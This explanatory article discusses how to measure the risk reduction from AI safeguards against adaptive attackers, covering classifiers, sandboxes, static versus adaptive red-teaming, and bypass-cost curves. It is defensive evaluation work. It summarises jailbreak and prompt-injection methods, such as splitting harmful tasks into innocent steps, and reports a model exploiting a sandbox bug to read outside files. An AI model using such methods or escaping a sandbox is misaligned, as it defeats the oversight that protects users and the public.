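# How Much a Safety Control Reduces Risk When the Attacker Adapts to It

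## What it means for a control to reduce risk

A safety control is any measure meant to stop an AI model, or a person using it, from causing harm. Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, put several controls around each model and often publish a success rate for them, such as the percentage of attacks in a test that a filter refused. That rate describes only the attacks in the test, but regulators, customers and the companies themselves need to know how much harm the control will prevent. The two can differ greatly, mainly because an attacker can switch methods when a control blocks them.

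A bypass is any success in getting past a control. When the control is a model's trained refusals or a filter on its conversations, a bypass is usually called a jailbreak.

### Three kinds of control

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, protected Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, with two classifiers, which are models that sort text into harmful and harmless. One read the user's request. The other read the answer as Claude wrote it, estimated after every word or word fragment how likely the whole answer was to be harmful, and cut the answer off once that estimate crossed a threshold. The team trained both on examples generated from a written list of rules, which allow explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. An answer in coded language can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the request, so Cunningham,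 Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the request and answer together.

A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network connections, without judging its actions, so that a mistake or a hijacking does limited damage. Programmers use sandboxes for coding agents, which are models that write and run commands on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that such a sandbox has to limit both file and network access, because an agent with free network access could send out the keys to other machines, and one with free file access could break out of the sandbox and regain network access. Even with both limits, Anthropic warns in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, isolation makes a breach less damaging but doesn't remove the risk, because an agent with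 any outward connection can leak whatever it can read. Sandboxes also have bugs. During outside testing of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw it exploit one to read files outside its environment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the incident as low in severity.

The third kind of control is a person who approves risky actions. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that a classifier would take over most of the checking. A high approval rate is weak evidence of this fatigue on its own, since most commands are harmless. But in a study that Anthropic commissioned,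 1,053 paid testers each encountered one plainly dangerous command, and only 143 stopped it.

### Risk, baseline and uplift

Risk here means expected harm over a period, such as deaths per year or dollars lost per year. It is calculated by multiplying the damage of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole argument on this quantity. Its hypothetical developer has to defend the claim that the expected large-scale harm from its AI assistant, with controls in place, does not exceed some threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also treats expected harm as the basic measure for misuse, but it found enough public evidence to calibrate a model only for cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a numerical estimate.

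*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks expected harm into factors that one can at least try to estimate separately:

risk per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An example with invented figures illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose that 100 criminals each attempt a fraud twice a year without any help from AI, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victims $5 million. The baseline, which is the expected harm if the attackers had no access to the AI system, is then 100 × 2 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $10 million a year. A company then releases a model with no controls. Attempts rise to 2.5 per criminal a year and the success rate rises to 4%, so expected harm rises to $50 million a year. The $40 million increase over the baseline is the model's uplift. When the company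 adds a control, attempts fall back to two per criminal and the success rate falls to 1.8%. The residual risk is the expected harm that remains, $18 million a year.

The control's absolute risk reduction is $32 million a year. Its relative risk reduction is 64% of the $50 million total, or 80% of the $40 million uplift. Both percentages are correct, and a company that wants to look good will quote the second. There is also a decent argument for using it, because no control on this model can reduce the other $10 million, which comes from crimes that did not need the model. Neither percentage shows how large the risk is. If the next version of the model offers criminals twice the uplift and the control still removes 80% of it, the remaining uplift doubles from $8 million to $16 million.

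A model can increase harm through any of the factors, and a control may affect some more than others. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between raising the chance that an attack succeeds, increasing the number of attacks, and enabling attacks on bigger and better defended victims. A classifier that slows every attacker might sharply cut the number of attacks but do nothing to stop a group patient enough to keep working on a valuable target.

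### Who is attacking

None of these factors has a value until someone has decided who the attackers are. A threat model records that decision, stating who the attackers are, what they want, and how much time, money and skill they have. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes this part of the first of its five steps. Before a developer chooses or tests controls, it should turn its general policies into requirements for those controls, and state which attackers and assumptions each requirement covers. This is needed because, as Goldstein and Sastry (2024) explain in *The PPOu Framework*, the likelihood of misuse depends on the attackers' skills, resources and intentions as well as on the model, and outsiders have trouble learning these facts about attackers.

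Clymer and colleagues define the attacker unusually precisely, as a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Their conclusions apply to such novices and would not carry over to a state intelligence service, which already has experts and would gain less from the model, but could also spend far more on getting past its controls.

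The choice of attacker also determines what counts as a failure. Sharma and colleagues worried about people without scientific training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, has to ask about many separate steps, and needs exact detail on each, so one leaked answer is of little use to them. A universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that gets answers to most harmful requests in a domain, would help them. The team built its tests around universal jailbreaks, reasoning that one in effect turns the model into a model without safeguards. With a coding agent, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker is a stranger who has hidden instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, one success may be all the attacker wanted.

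A red team is a group of people or programs that plays the attacker in a test, attacking a control to find its weaknesses. Goldstein and Sastry compare ways of organising one. Employees know the system best, but they may think alike, and they have reason to play down a risk when their company wants to release the system. Outside contractors bring other expertise, but nondisclosure agreements may keep them from speaking up. An independent body, such as a government institute, could oversee the work instead. Red-teamers have to be at least as good as the attackers they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues make this an explicit premise of their argument, which assumes that red-teamers are more competent on average than the novices they represent, with comparable resources and a real incentive to win.

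A control's test results depend on who attacks it, as one result from Cunningham and colleagues shows. Participants in a bounty programme, which pays for each weakness found, attacked a version of the classifiers with 569,000 queries and never found a method that answered all the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts working outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, did find universal jailbreaks for that same version. Test attackers can also have advantages that most real attackers lack. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the threat model behind its prompt-injection tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets many tries at each.

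### What "99% blocked" can mean

Developers most often report a control's success rate as the share of attempts it blocks, or as the complement, the attack success rate. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts with classifiers, compared with 14% without them. Such a figure is not the share of attackers stopped, as a little arithmetic shows.

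If a classifier blocks 99% of harmful attempts, someone who tries once has a 1% chance of getting through. If every attempt has that same chance and is independent of the others, someone who tries n times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 10% for 10 attempts, about 63% for 100, and over 99% for 500.

That still assumes an attacker who learns nothing. Suppose instead that the first success reveals a method that works every time afterwards. The attacker needs 100 attempts on average to find it, and from then on the classifier might as well be switched off. Here is the same classifier facing the same 1,000 attempts in three different worlds:

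| Who makes the 1,000 attempts | Expected harmful answers | Attackers who get at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, one attempt each | 10 | 10 of 1,000 |
| 10 people, 100 independent attempts each | 10 | about 6 of 10 |
| 1 person, whose first success is reusable | about 900 | almost certainly that person |

If the person in the last row publishes the method, the next thousand people don't need to search for one. A static test runs a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the control, so it would give 99% in all three worlds.

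Real red-teaming data show the same gap. Participants submitted 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and found 13 attacks that Cunningham and colleagues class as high-risk, meaning that each drew harmfully detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. That is only one per 53,000 queries, but four of the 13 drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's, and participants reported that finding one took 27 hours on average.

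The formula with independent attempts can also overstate the attacker's chance of success. In the coding tests for Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios, with the model reasoning at length before it acted and no extra safeguards switched on. Anthropic reports that 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that same chance, about 27 scenarios would have been broken. Only 13 were, so the successes must have been concentrated in the weaker scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for an older model, which a single strong prompt injection beat in 4.7% of cases and a hundred attempts beat in 63%. Independence would have predicted 99%. The share of successful attempts and the number of scenarios broken can even move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added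 a detector for injected instructions to Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts in the coding tests fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios broken rose from eight to eleven. That may well be noise, but a reader given only one of the two figures would not know that they disagreed.

### Harm prevented, and false alarms

The number of attackers who get past a control doesn't show how much harm they do. In a proposal for grading jailbreaks by severity, Anthropic points out that some unlock only minor misbehaviour while others unlock a wide range of dangerous outputs, so a simple count of bypasses treats very different failures as equal. A jailbreak can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, which it answered with 74.2% accuracy when asked normally. Under two jailbreaks that scramble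 requests and answers, accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3%. An attacker using the second would have got past the control but received mostly wrong answers. The difference between the two suggests, however, that a better method would reduce accuracy less.

The harm a control prevents also depends on what blocked attackers do next, and on whether those who could get through think it is worth the effort. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* identifies this as the missing link between what evaluations measure and risk. A developer can decide whether to release a model only if it knows what level of a measured quantity corresponds to an acceptable level of risk. The institute, working with Clymer and colleagues, proposes measuring the effort a bypass takes and then estimating how many attackers that effort would deter.

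False alarms, the harmless requests that a control blocks, matter to any claim about effectiveness because a control can block 100% of attacks by blocking everything. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on ordinary traffic, and their successors reduced the rate of flagged traffic to 0.05%. Because real attacks are rare, even rates this low can mean that most blocked conversations are innocent. If 100 of ten million conversations are harmful (an invented proportion), a flag rate of 0.05% means 5,000 blocked conversations, at least 4,900 of them innocent. A rate of 0.38% means 38,000 blocked conversations. The rate also depends on the unit counted. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its early data showed that more than 95% of sessions ran without any classifier intervening, according to a company statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable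 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fewer than one session in twenty was therefore blocked, and some of those blocks were presumably correct. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic knowingly accepted that its classifiers would still block some benign work in exchange for a wider safety margin around a model with stronger hacking skills.

A developer can trade false alarms against missed attacks by moving a threshold, so the two rates are meaningful only when measured on the same system at the same setting. The results in *Constitutional Classifiers* come from two versions of the system. The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got all ten target questions answered at even half the detail of an unprotected model, though some did extract pieces of harmful information. That prototype refused far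 more harmless requests than the later version. The 95% and 0.38-point figures both come from the later version, and the 95% was measured in automated tests.

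## Why tests must let the attacker adapt

A test built from a list of known jailbreaks includes only methods that someone thought of before the test began. Real attackers try the finished control, see which attempts it blocks, and look for something it lets through. An attacker who learns how a control works and changes method to defeat it is called an adaptive adversary. Researchers have repeatedly designed attacks for a specific control and got past it most of the time, even though it had stopped nearly everything in tests with a fixed list of attacks.

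### Knowledge, feedback, budget and order

That definition covers both a teenager rewording a refused question and a laboratory with its own copy of the control. A test result therefore means little until the testers state what their attacker knows, what the attacker sees after each attempt, what resources the attacker has, and whether the attacker or the defender moves last.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, sort attackers by what they know about the control. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know the control exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of control it is and how it was trained, but has no copy. A perfect-knowledge attacker has a copy, including its parameters, and can practise on it in private. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, tell testers to assume an attacker who knows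 exactly how the control works, and they give a control almost no credit for stopping an attacker who doesn't know it exists.

The assumption that the attacker knows how a defence works comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened Kerckhoffs's principle to "the enemy knows the system". A system's design is hard to hide for long and slow to replace once it leaks, whereas a key takes moments to change. Carlini and colleagues similarly let developers of AI systems keep small secrets, provided that the developer can easily replace the secret after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A random number drawn afresh for each request meets both conditions. The wording of a chatbot's hidden instructions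 is a much weaker secret, because people regularly get chatbots to reveal it.

Even an attacker who knows nothing about a control can learn from what it blocks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internal workings, attackers who see the numerical scores behind each output, and attackers who see only the output. Scores help an attacker much more than a bare refusal does. For example, a filter's confidence score shows which of two blocked attempts came closer to getting through, so the attacker can build on that one.

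The attacker's budget may be a number of attempts, a sum of money, computing time or hours of skilled work. The attacker moves after the developer has fixed the control. A static test reverses this order, because the developer may have seen the test attacks, or similar ones, while building the control. Some developers train their controls on published attacks and then test them on other attacks from the same collections.

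### A worst case instead of an average

The difference between the two kinds of test can be written down. Let p(a, t) be the chance that attack a gets past the control on harmful task t. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks F and estimates

static success rate = average over tasks t of [ average over attacks a in F of p(a, t) ]

An adaptive test aims at a different quantity. Let A(B) be all the attacks that an attacker with budget B could find and carry out. Then

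worst-case success rate at budget B = average over tasks t of [ maximum over attacks a in A(B) of p(a, t) ]

The second formula replaces an average over attacks with a maximum, because an attacker who finds a method that works has no reason to keep using the others.

The static success rate can be far below the worst-case rate. Suppose a tester tries 100 known attacks on each of 20 harmful tasks, and exactly one attack works on each task, a different one each time. The static rate is 1%, but an attacker who can try all 100 will succeed at every task, so the worst-case rate is 100%. If instead the same attack works on all 20 tasks and the others always fail, both rates stay the same, but that attack is a universal jailbreak. To distinguish the two cases, the tester needs to measure the best single attack's success rate across all tasks, which is 5% in the first case and 100% in the second.

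No one can calculate the worst-case rate exactly, because that would require trying every attack. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that any particular attack gives only a lower bound on it. Tests therefore make controls look safer than they are, and weak attacks make them look safest. A control can score well because few attacks work against it, or because many do but the tester's method is bad at finding them. Running more of the same tests can't distinguish between these two explanations. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while someone deliberately looking for it might find it quickly.

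### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers first learned this with image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and from about 2014 researchers published many defences, or controls, against this. Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting altered pictures. One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. When they redesigned the attack to evade the detector too, it succeeded every time, with changes to the picture only about 10% larger. They also found ways past the other nine.

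A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. All nine were claimed to resist attackers who knew everything about them. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, the slope that an attack program follows to find which small change will most increase the classifier's error. This made standard attacks fail, but small changes could still cause errors. Athalye and colleagues used approximate gradients to break six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part.

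Researchers then began to test their own defences adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They took 13 recent defences, almost all of which had passed such tests, and got past all 13. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that had beaten an older defence without refitting it to the new one, so a test can be called adaptive and still be static in practice.

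Adaptive attacks can be automated to some extent, although Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that they could not be, because each defence needed its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles attacks to suit a given defence. Tested on 24 defences, it did clearly better than the best standard toolkit against ten and about as well or better against the rest.

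Language models are harder to test than image classifiers, for which researchers agreed to consider only small changes to a picture and could calculate how wrong the classifier was. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that any text might be a jailbreak, that no formula defines a harmful answer, and that gradients are a poor guide when the attacker has to change whole words. Testers often use another language model to judge the answers. If the control uses the same model to decide what to block, it will get a perfect score whatever it lets through, because the control and the test rely on the same judgments.

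### Twelve controls for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, carried out the largest exercise of this kind on controls for language models. They chose 12 controls of four types:

- Three add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks off trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds wording that a program has tuned to discourage harmful answers.
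- Three retrain the model on examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign).
- Four are separate filters that look for attacks (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor).
- Two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel, for instance, asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to, the text has probably hijacked it.

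The team used four kinds of attack, all of which repeat a cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. Gradient attacks estimate which small changes would improve the score and make those changes. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work, and the team gave this model the methods section of the paper describing each control. In search attacks, a language model rewrites its more promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries. In the fourth kind, people write the attacks.

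No control faced all four kinds of attack, because the team picked whichever ones it expected to work best. Eight controls faced search attacks and human attackers. The other four faced reinforcement learning, and one of these, RPO, also faced a gradient attack. Choosing attacks this way was reasonable because the aim was to find out whether each control would break, but it means the results can't be used to rank the controls against each other.

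Most of the 12 defenses originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them. Their reinforcement learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Their search attack succeeded in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign, for which the reported rate in a static test was 2%. PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, with an attack success rate of 71%. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the team measured success rates as low as 1% with static attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones.

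Those last figures do not hold for every model. The controls tested against search were protecting agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against an agent that does office work, such as handling email. Here are some of Nasr and colleagues' results for two underlying models. The query counts are the medians that search needed in the cases where it succeeded.

| Control | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Adaptive | Queries | GPT-5 Mini: static | Adaptive | Queries |
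|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The static column for GPT-5 Mini shows a 0% attack success rate in every row, including the one with no control. A developer relying on it would conclude that the model needed no protection and that all five controls were equally good. However, adaptive attacks succeeded against the unprotected model in 75% of cases. PromptGuard did not change that rate, while Spotlighting lowered it to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini, which seems likely, though they did not test this.

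PIGuard's figures were better, but the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter on, compared with 74% without it. Tuning the filter to interfere less might also remove some of the protection.

MELON, the second of the controls that depend on a secret, gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy helps. It runs the agent twice, the second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. Against one model, search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker had no information about this mechanism and in 95% when the attacker had the full description. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little, but most attacks still succeeded.

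In the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes over 40 challenges. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, but nobody told them which control they faced, or whether there was one. According to Nasr and colleagues, they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69%. That comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario that the program attacked once. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Automated attackers are built on language models, which have improved a great deal since October 2025, so any human lead may be gone.

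The competition also shows that an average over attempts can reveal little. No more than 2.4% of submissions got past MELON on any model, so a developer could have advertised a block rate above 97%, even though participants had produced 69 working attacks.

Testers also need to count successes carefully. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to get a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which achieved nothing an attacker would want. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases from their results.

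### Adapting, or just trying again

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts and a stronger method than the attacker in a static test. Some of the difference between static and adaptive results could come from those advantages rather than from what the attacker learns about the control.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight controls on agents built from two small open models, using 100 prompt-injection test cases. The attacker had full access to the agent and the control, and used gradient methods to add a tailored string of text to the injected instruction. More than half of these attacks succeeded against each control. A trained detector that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the tailored ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

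The original, fixed attacks worked on the second agent only 9% of the time with no control, while optimised attacks worked more than 50% of the time with controls in place. The difference reflects the power of the optimisation as much as any weakness in the controls, so it doesn't show that adding controls made the agent over five times easier to hijack. Nasr and colleagues avoid this problem by running the same search with and without each control.

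*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closer to isolating the effect of learning. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked one another in 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model reviews a scientific paper, and the attacking model tries to get the paper accepted by controlling the author's reply to the reviewers. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could see all its earlier attempts and the replies to them. The defending model started afresh each round, as it would if a real attacker kept opening new conversations.

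The attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests in the first round, depending on the defending model. Over 15 rounds they succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8%, and the rate was still rising at the end. Cisco found a similar gap when it tested 15 proprietary models. Success ranged from about 2% to 65% with a single prompt, and from about 8% to 88% when the attacker could adapt over several turns.

That increase could have come from repeated attempts alone, without any learning. If every round had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 rounds would produce at least one success 14% of the time, which is within the range that Jain and colleagues observed. To separate the two explanations, they gave all attackers 15 attempts in three of the scenarios but hid the earlier attempts and replies from half of them. Attackers who could see the history won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none of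 36. The samples are small, but a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times. In these scenarios at least, nearly all the danger came from attackers learning from their earlier attempts.

Jain and colleagues also saved 62 winning sequences of attacks and replayed them unchanged, as a static test would. A sequence worked again 67% of the time against the model it had originally beaten, and 12% of the time against the other two models. This may explain many of the low figures in static tests. A developer who tests a new model on attacks collected from older ones is measuring how well those attacks transfer, and most transfer badly, even between models that are about equally easy to beat with fresh attacks.

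The choice of attacker matters nearly as much as the chance to adapt. With the same scenarios, rounds and opponents, Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17. A test that used only GPT-5.4 would have made all three defending models look much safer. Some models may do badly as attackers because their training leads them to refuse the work, but a criminal could avoid this problem by using a model that refuses less often.

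### Unlimited computing power

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power. Carlini and colleagues go further and ask testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends whatever time it takes. A developer might fairly object that no such person exists. The novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has less than $30,000. And if an attacker with endless resources always wins eventually, every control fails the test, so the results can't help the developer choose between them.

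Breaking these controls took little computing. Where search succeeded against an AgentDojo control, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the control and the model, and most runs stopped improving after 100 or 200. Some methods need far more queries. A well-known gradient attack makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000, to produce one short string of text, but Nasr and colleagues needed it for only one control, which reinforcement learning also beat. These counts leave out the work of the specialists who designed the attacks, which may have been the larger part of the effort.

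Some defences hold up under adaptive tests. One of the nine image defences that Athalye and colleagues examined trains the classifier on pictures altered to fool it, generating new ones throughout training. It kept 47% accuracy under their attacks, and they found nothing to contradict its makers' claims. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that fix their plan of action before reading any outside material, because instructions injected into that material would be bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Such agents can do fewer kinds of work, but the protection is real. Jain and colleagues tested an extra paragraph of instructions telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. It cut successful attacks from 13 of 45 to none in one scenario and from 10 of 45 to none in another. In a third scenario, where the attacker was after a password, 18 of 45 attacks succeeded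 with or without the paragraph.

The objection is partly right, because whether anyone can break a control is a separate question from how much effort breaking it takes. Nasr and colleagues say they studied only the first question. They accept that a cipher is secure if breaking it would take more computing power than exists, but they don't consider a control secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could defeat it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for security, but it discards information that is useful for estimating risk, since many would-be attackers don't have such a cluster or wouldn't think the result worth running it for a day. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

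A risk estimate needs the attacker's worst-case success rate at several budgets of time, money and skill, so that a developer can look up the rate for the attackers in the threat model. Jain and colleagues' results at one round and at fifteen give the rate at two budgets. It was still rising at fifteen rounds, so the results don't show how high it would be after a hundred.

The tester should have a larger budget than the typical attacker. Novices can use a universal jailbreak that an expert has published, so even a developer who worries only about novices has to know what a much better attacker could find.

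## Measuring a control by what it costs to get past

The bypass cost is the time, money or skill that an attacker must spend to get past a control. It varies between attackers, so the fullest description of it is a curve that gives the success rate at every budget:

D(b) = the chance that an attacker who spends up to b gets past the control

An ordinary test measures one point on this curve, and two controls can match at that point but differ everywhere else. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write an article defaming a public figure. One writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With a limit of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort. The work factor, an older measure from computer security, would distinguish them because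 it measures how much computation an adversary needs to break a system.

### Success plotted against effort

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured effort by counting the arithmetic operations behind each attack, including those of the target model and of any model that helped to write the attack. They tested ten small open models with three methods. Templates wrap the request in a stock disguise. In refinement, a second model rewrites the request after each refusal. The gradient method needs a copy of the target. Each attack had up to ten steps. Here are the results for one model, Qwen3-4B, and for a version of it with extra safety training:

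| Attack | Success within ten steps: ordinary version | Safety-trained version | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success: ordinary version | Safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Refinement | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189 |

The training cut the success rate of refinement by 23 percentage points, but it raised the cost of using templates, the cheapest method against both versions, by only 16%. It also made the gradient attack more successful. A developer who tested only with refinement would miss both of these results. The cost of bypassing a control is the cost of the cheapest attack that still works, so testers have to try several kinds of attack.

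Counting operations puts very different attacks on one scale, but it leaves out human work. The computing in these tests also cost almost nothing, so it would not deter anyone who wanted a harmful answer. Even the gradient runs took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request.

### Attackers who give up

Many attackers stop before they succeed, which makes the curve hard to measure. If a tester quits after ten hours, we know only that the bypass would have taken that tester more than ten hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored. They have long handled the same problem in medical trials that end while some patients are still alive, using methods called survival analysis.

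Suppose ten testers attack a control. Two succeed after 5 hours, four give up after 10, two succeed after 20, and the last two give up after 40. Four of the ten succeeded, but a 40% success rate would treat the four who left after 10 hours as if they had kept trying and failed. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard tool for this, includes only the people still trying when each success occurs. At hour 5, two of ten succeeded, so the estimated chance of not succeeding by then is 0.8. At hour 20, two of the remaining four succeeded, which reduces it to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The estimated chance of success within 20 hours is therefore 60%.

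Averaging only the successful testers' times would be more misleading, because the resulting 12.5 hours leaves out the 120 hours that the other six testers spent finding nothing. The 27 hours that participants reported for each serious attack on Anthropic's older classifiers is the same kind of average, so it understates how long an attacker starting out should expect to take.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, applied survival analysis to attacks on AI agents. Their program invents a harmless-looking user and splits a harmful job into innocent-looking steps. An attacking model then talks the agent through the steps, changing its approach after each refusal. The team calls one such plan a strategy. For each of 176 harmful prompts, the attacker could try up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each, and it stopped at the first success. If S is the number of the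 first strategy that works, the discovery function is

Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s)

and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of it is

1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₛ/nₛ)

where n₁ is the number of prompts on which the attacker tried a first strategy, d₁ is the number on which that strategy worked, and so on.

By the tenth strategy, the attacker had succeeded on about 85% of prompts against the open model Qwen3-Next and about 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Talokar and colleagues also scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed. Most of the harm came within the first five strategies, and doubling the number of strategies to ten raised the score only from 67.8 to 72.7 for Qwen3-Next and from 28.0 to 32.3 for Claude.

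They summarise each curve by adding up Dis(s) over the ten strategies. If an agent gives way on 60% of prompts at the first strategy and on no more after that, its total is 6. If another agent resists every strategy until the tenth, then gives way on 60%, its total is 0.6. The attack's final success rate is the same for both agents, but the second takes far more effort to attack.

Survival analysis can also estimate the hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy works after all earlier ones have failed. If the hazard rises, the attacker is probably learning; if it falls, the easy cases have probably dropped out, leaving the hard ones. Talokar and colleagues used hazards to compare languages. Against Qwen3-Next, each strategy in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times as likely to succeed as one in English, largely because the agent used its tools clumsily in Telugu. Against Gemini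 3 Flash, Urdu raised the chance of success by a factor of between 1.18 and 2.08.

Every unsuccessful attack in this study ended at the same limit, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate is just the share of prompts broken so far. The method makes a difference when attackers stop at different times, as people do in a bounty programme, but it then assumes that those who stopped had the same prospects as those who carried on. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many answers a model gives before an unsafe one appears. They satisfy a version of this assumption by fixing the number of tries for each prompt in advance, and they warn against changing it in response to the answers. In a bounty programme, people who are getting nowhere tend to leave, so the estimate has them succeeding sooner than they would have and makes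 the control look weaker than it is against attackers like them.

### A price in dollars

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group generated its attacks. The researchers collected 67 building blocks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some frame the harmful request, and others disguise its text or follow up on the model's first answer. They can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from pieces that tend to work. The team left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they would have cost too much to run at this scale.

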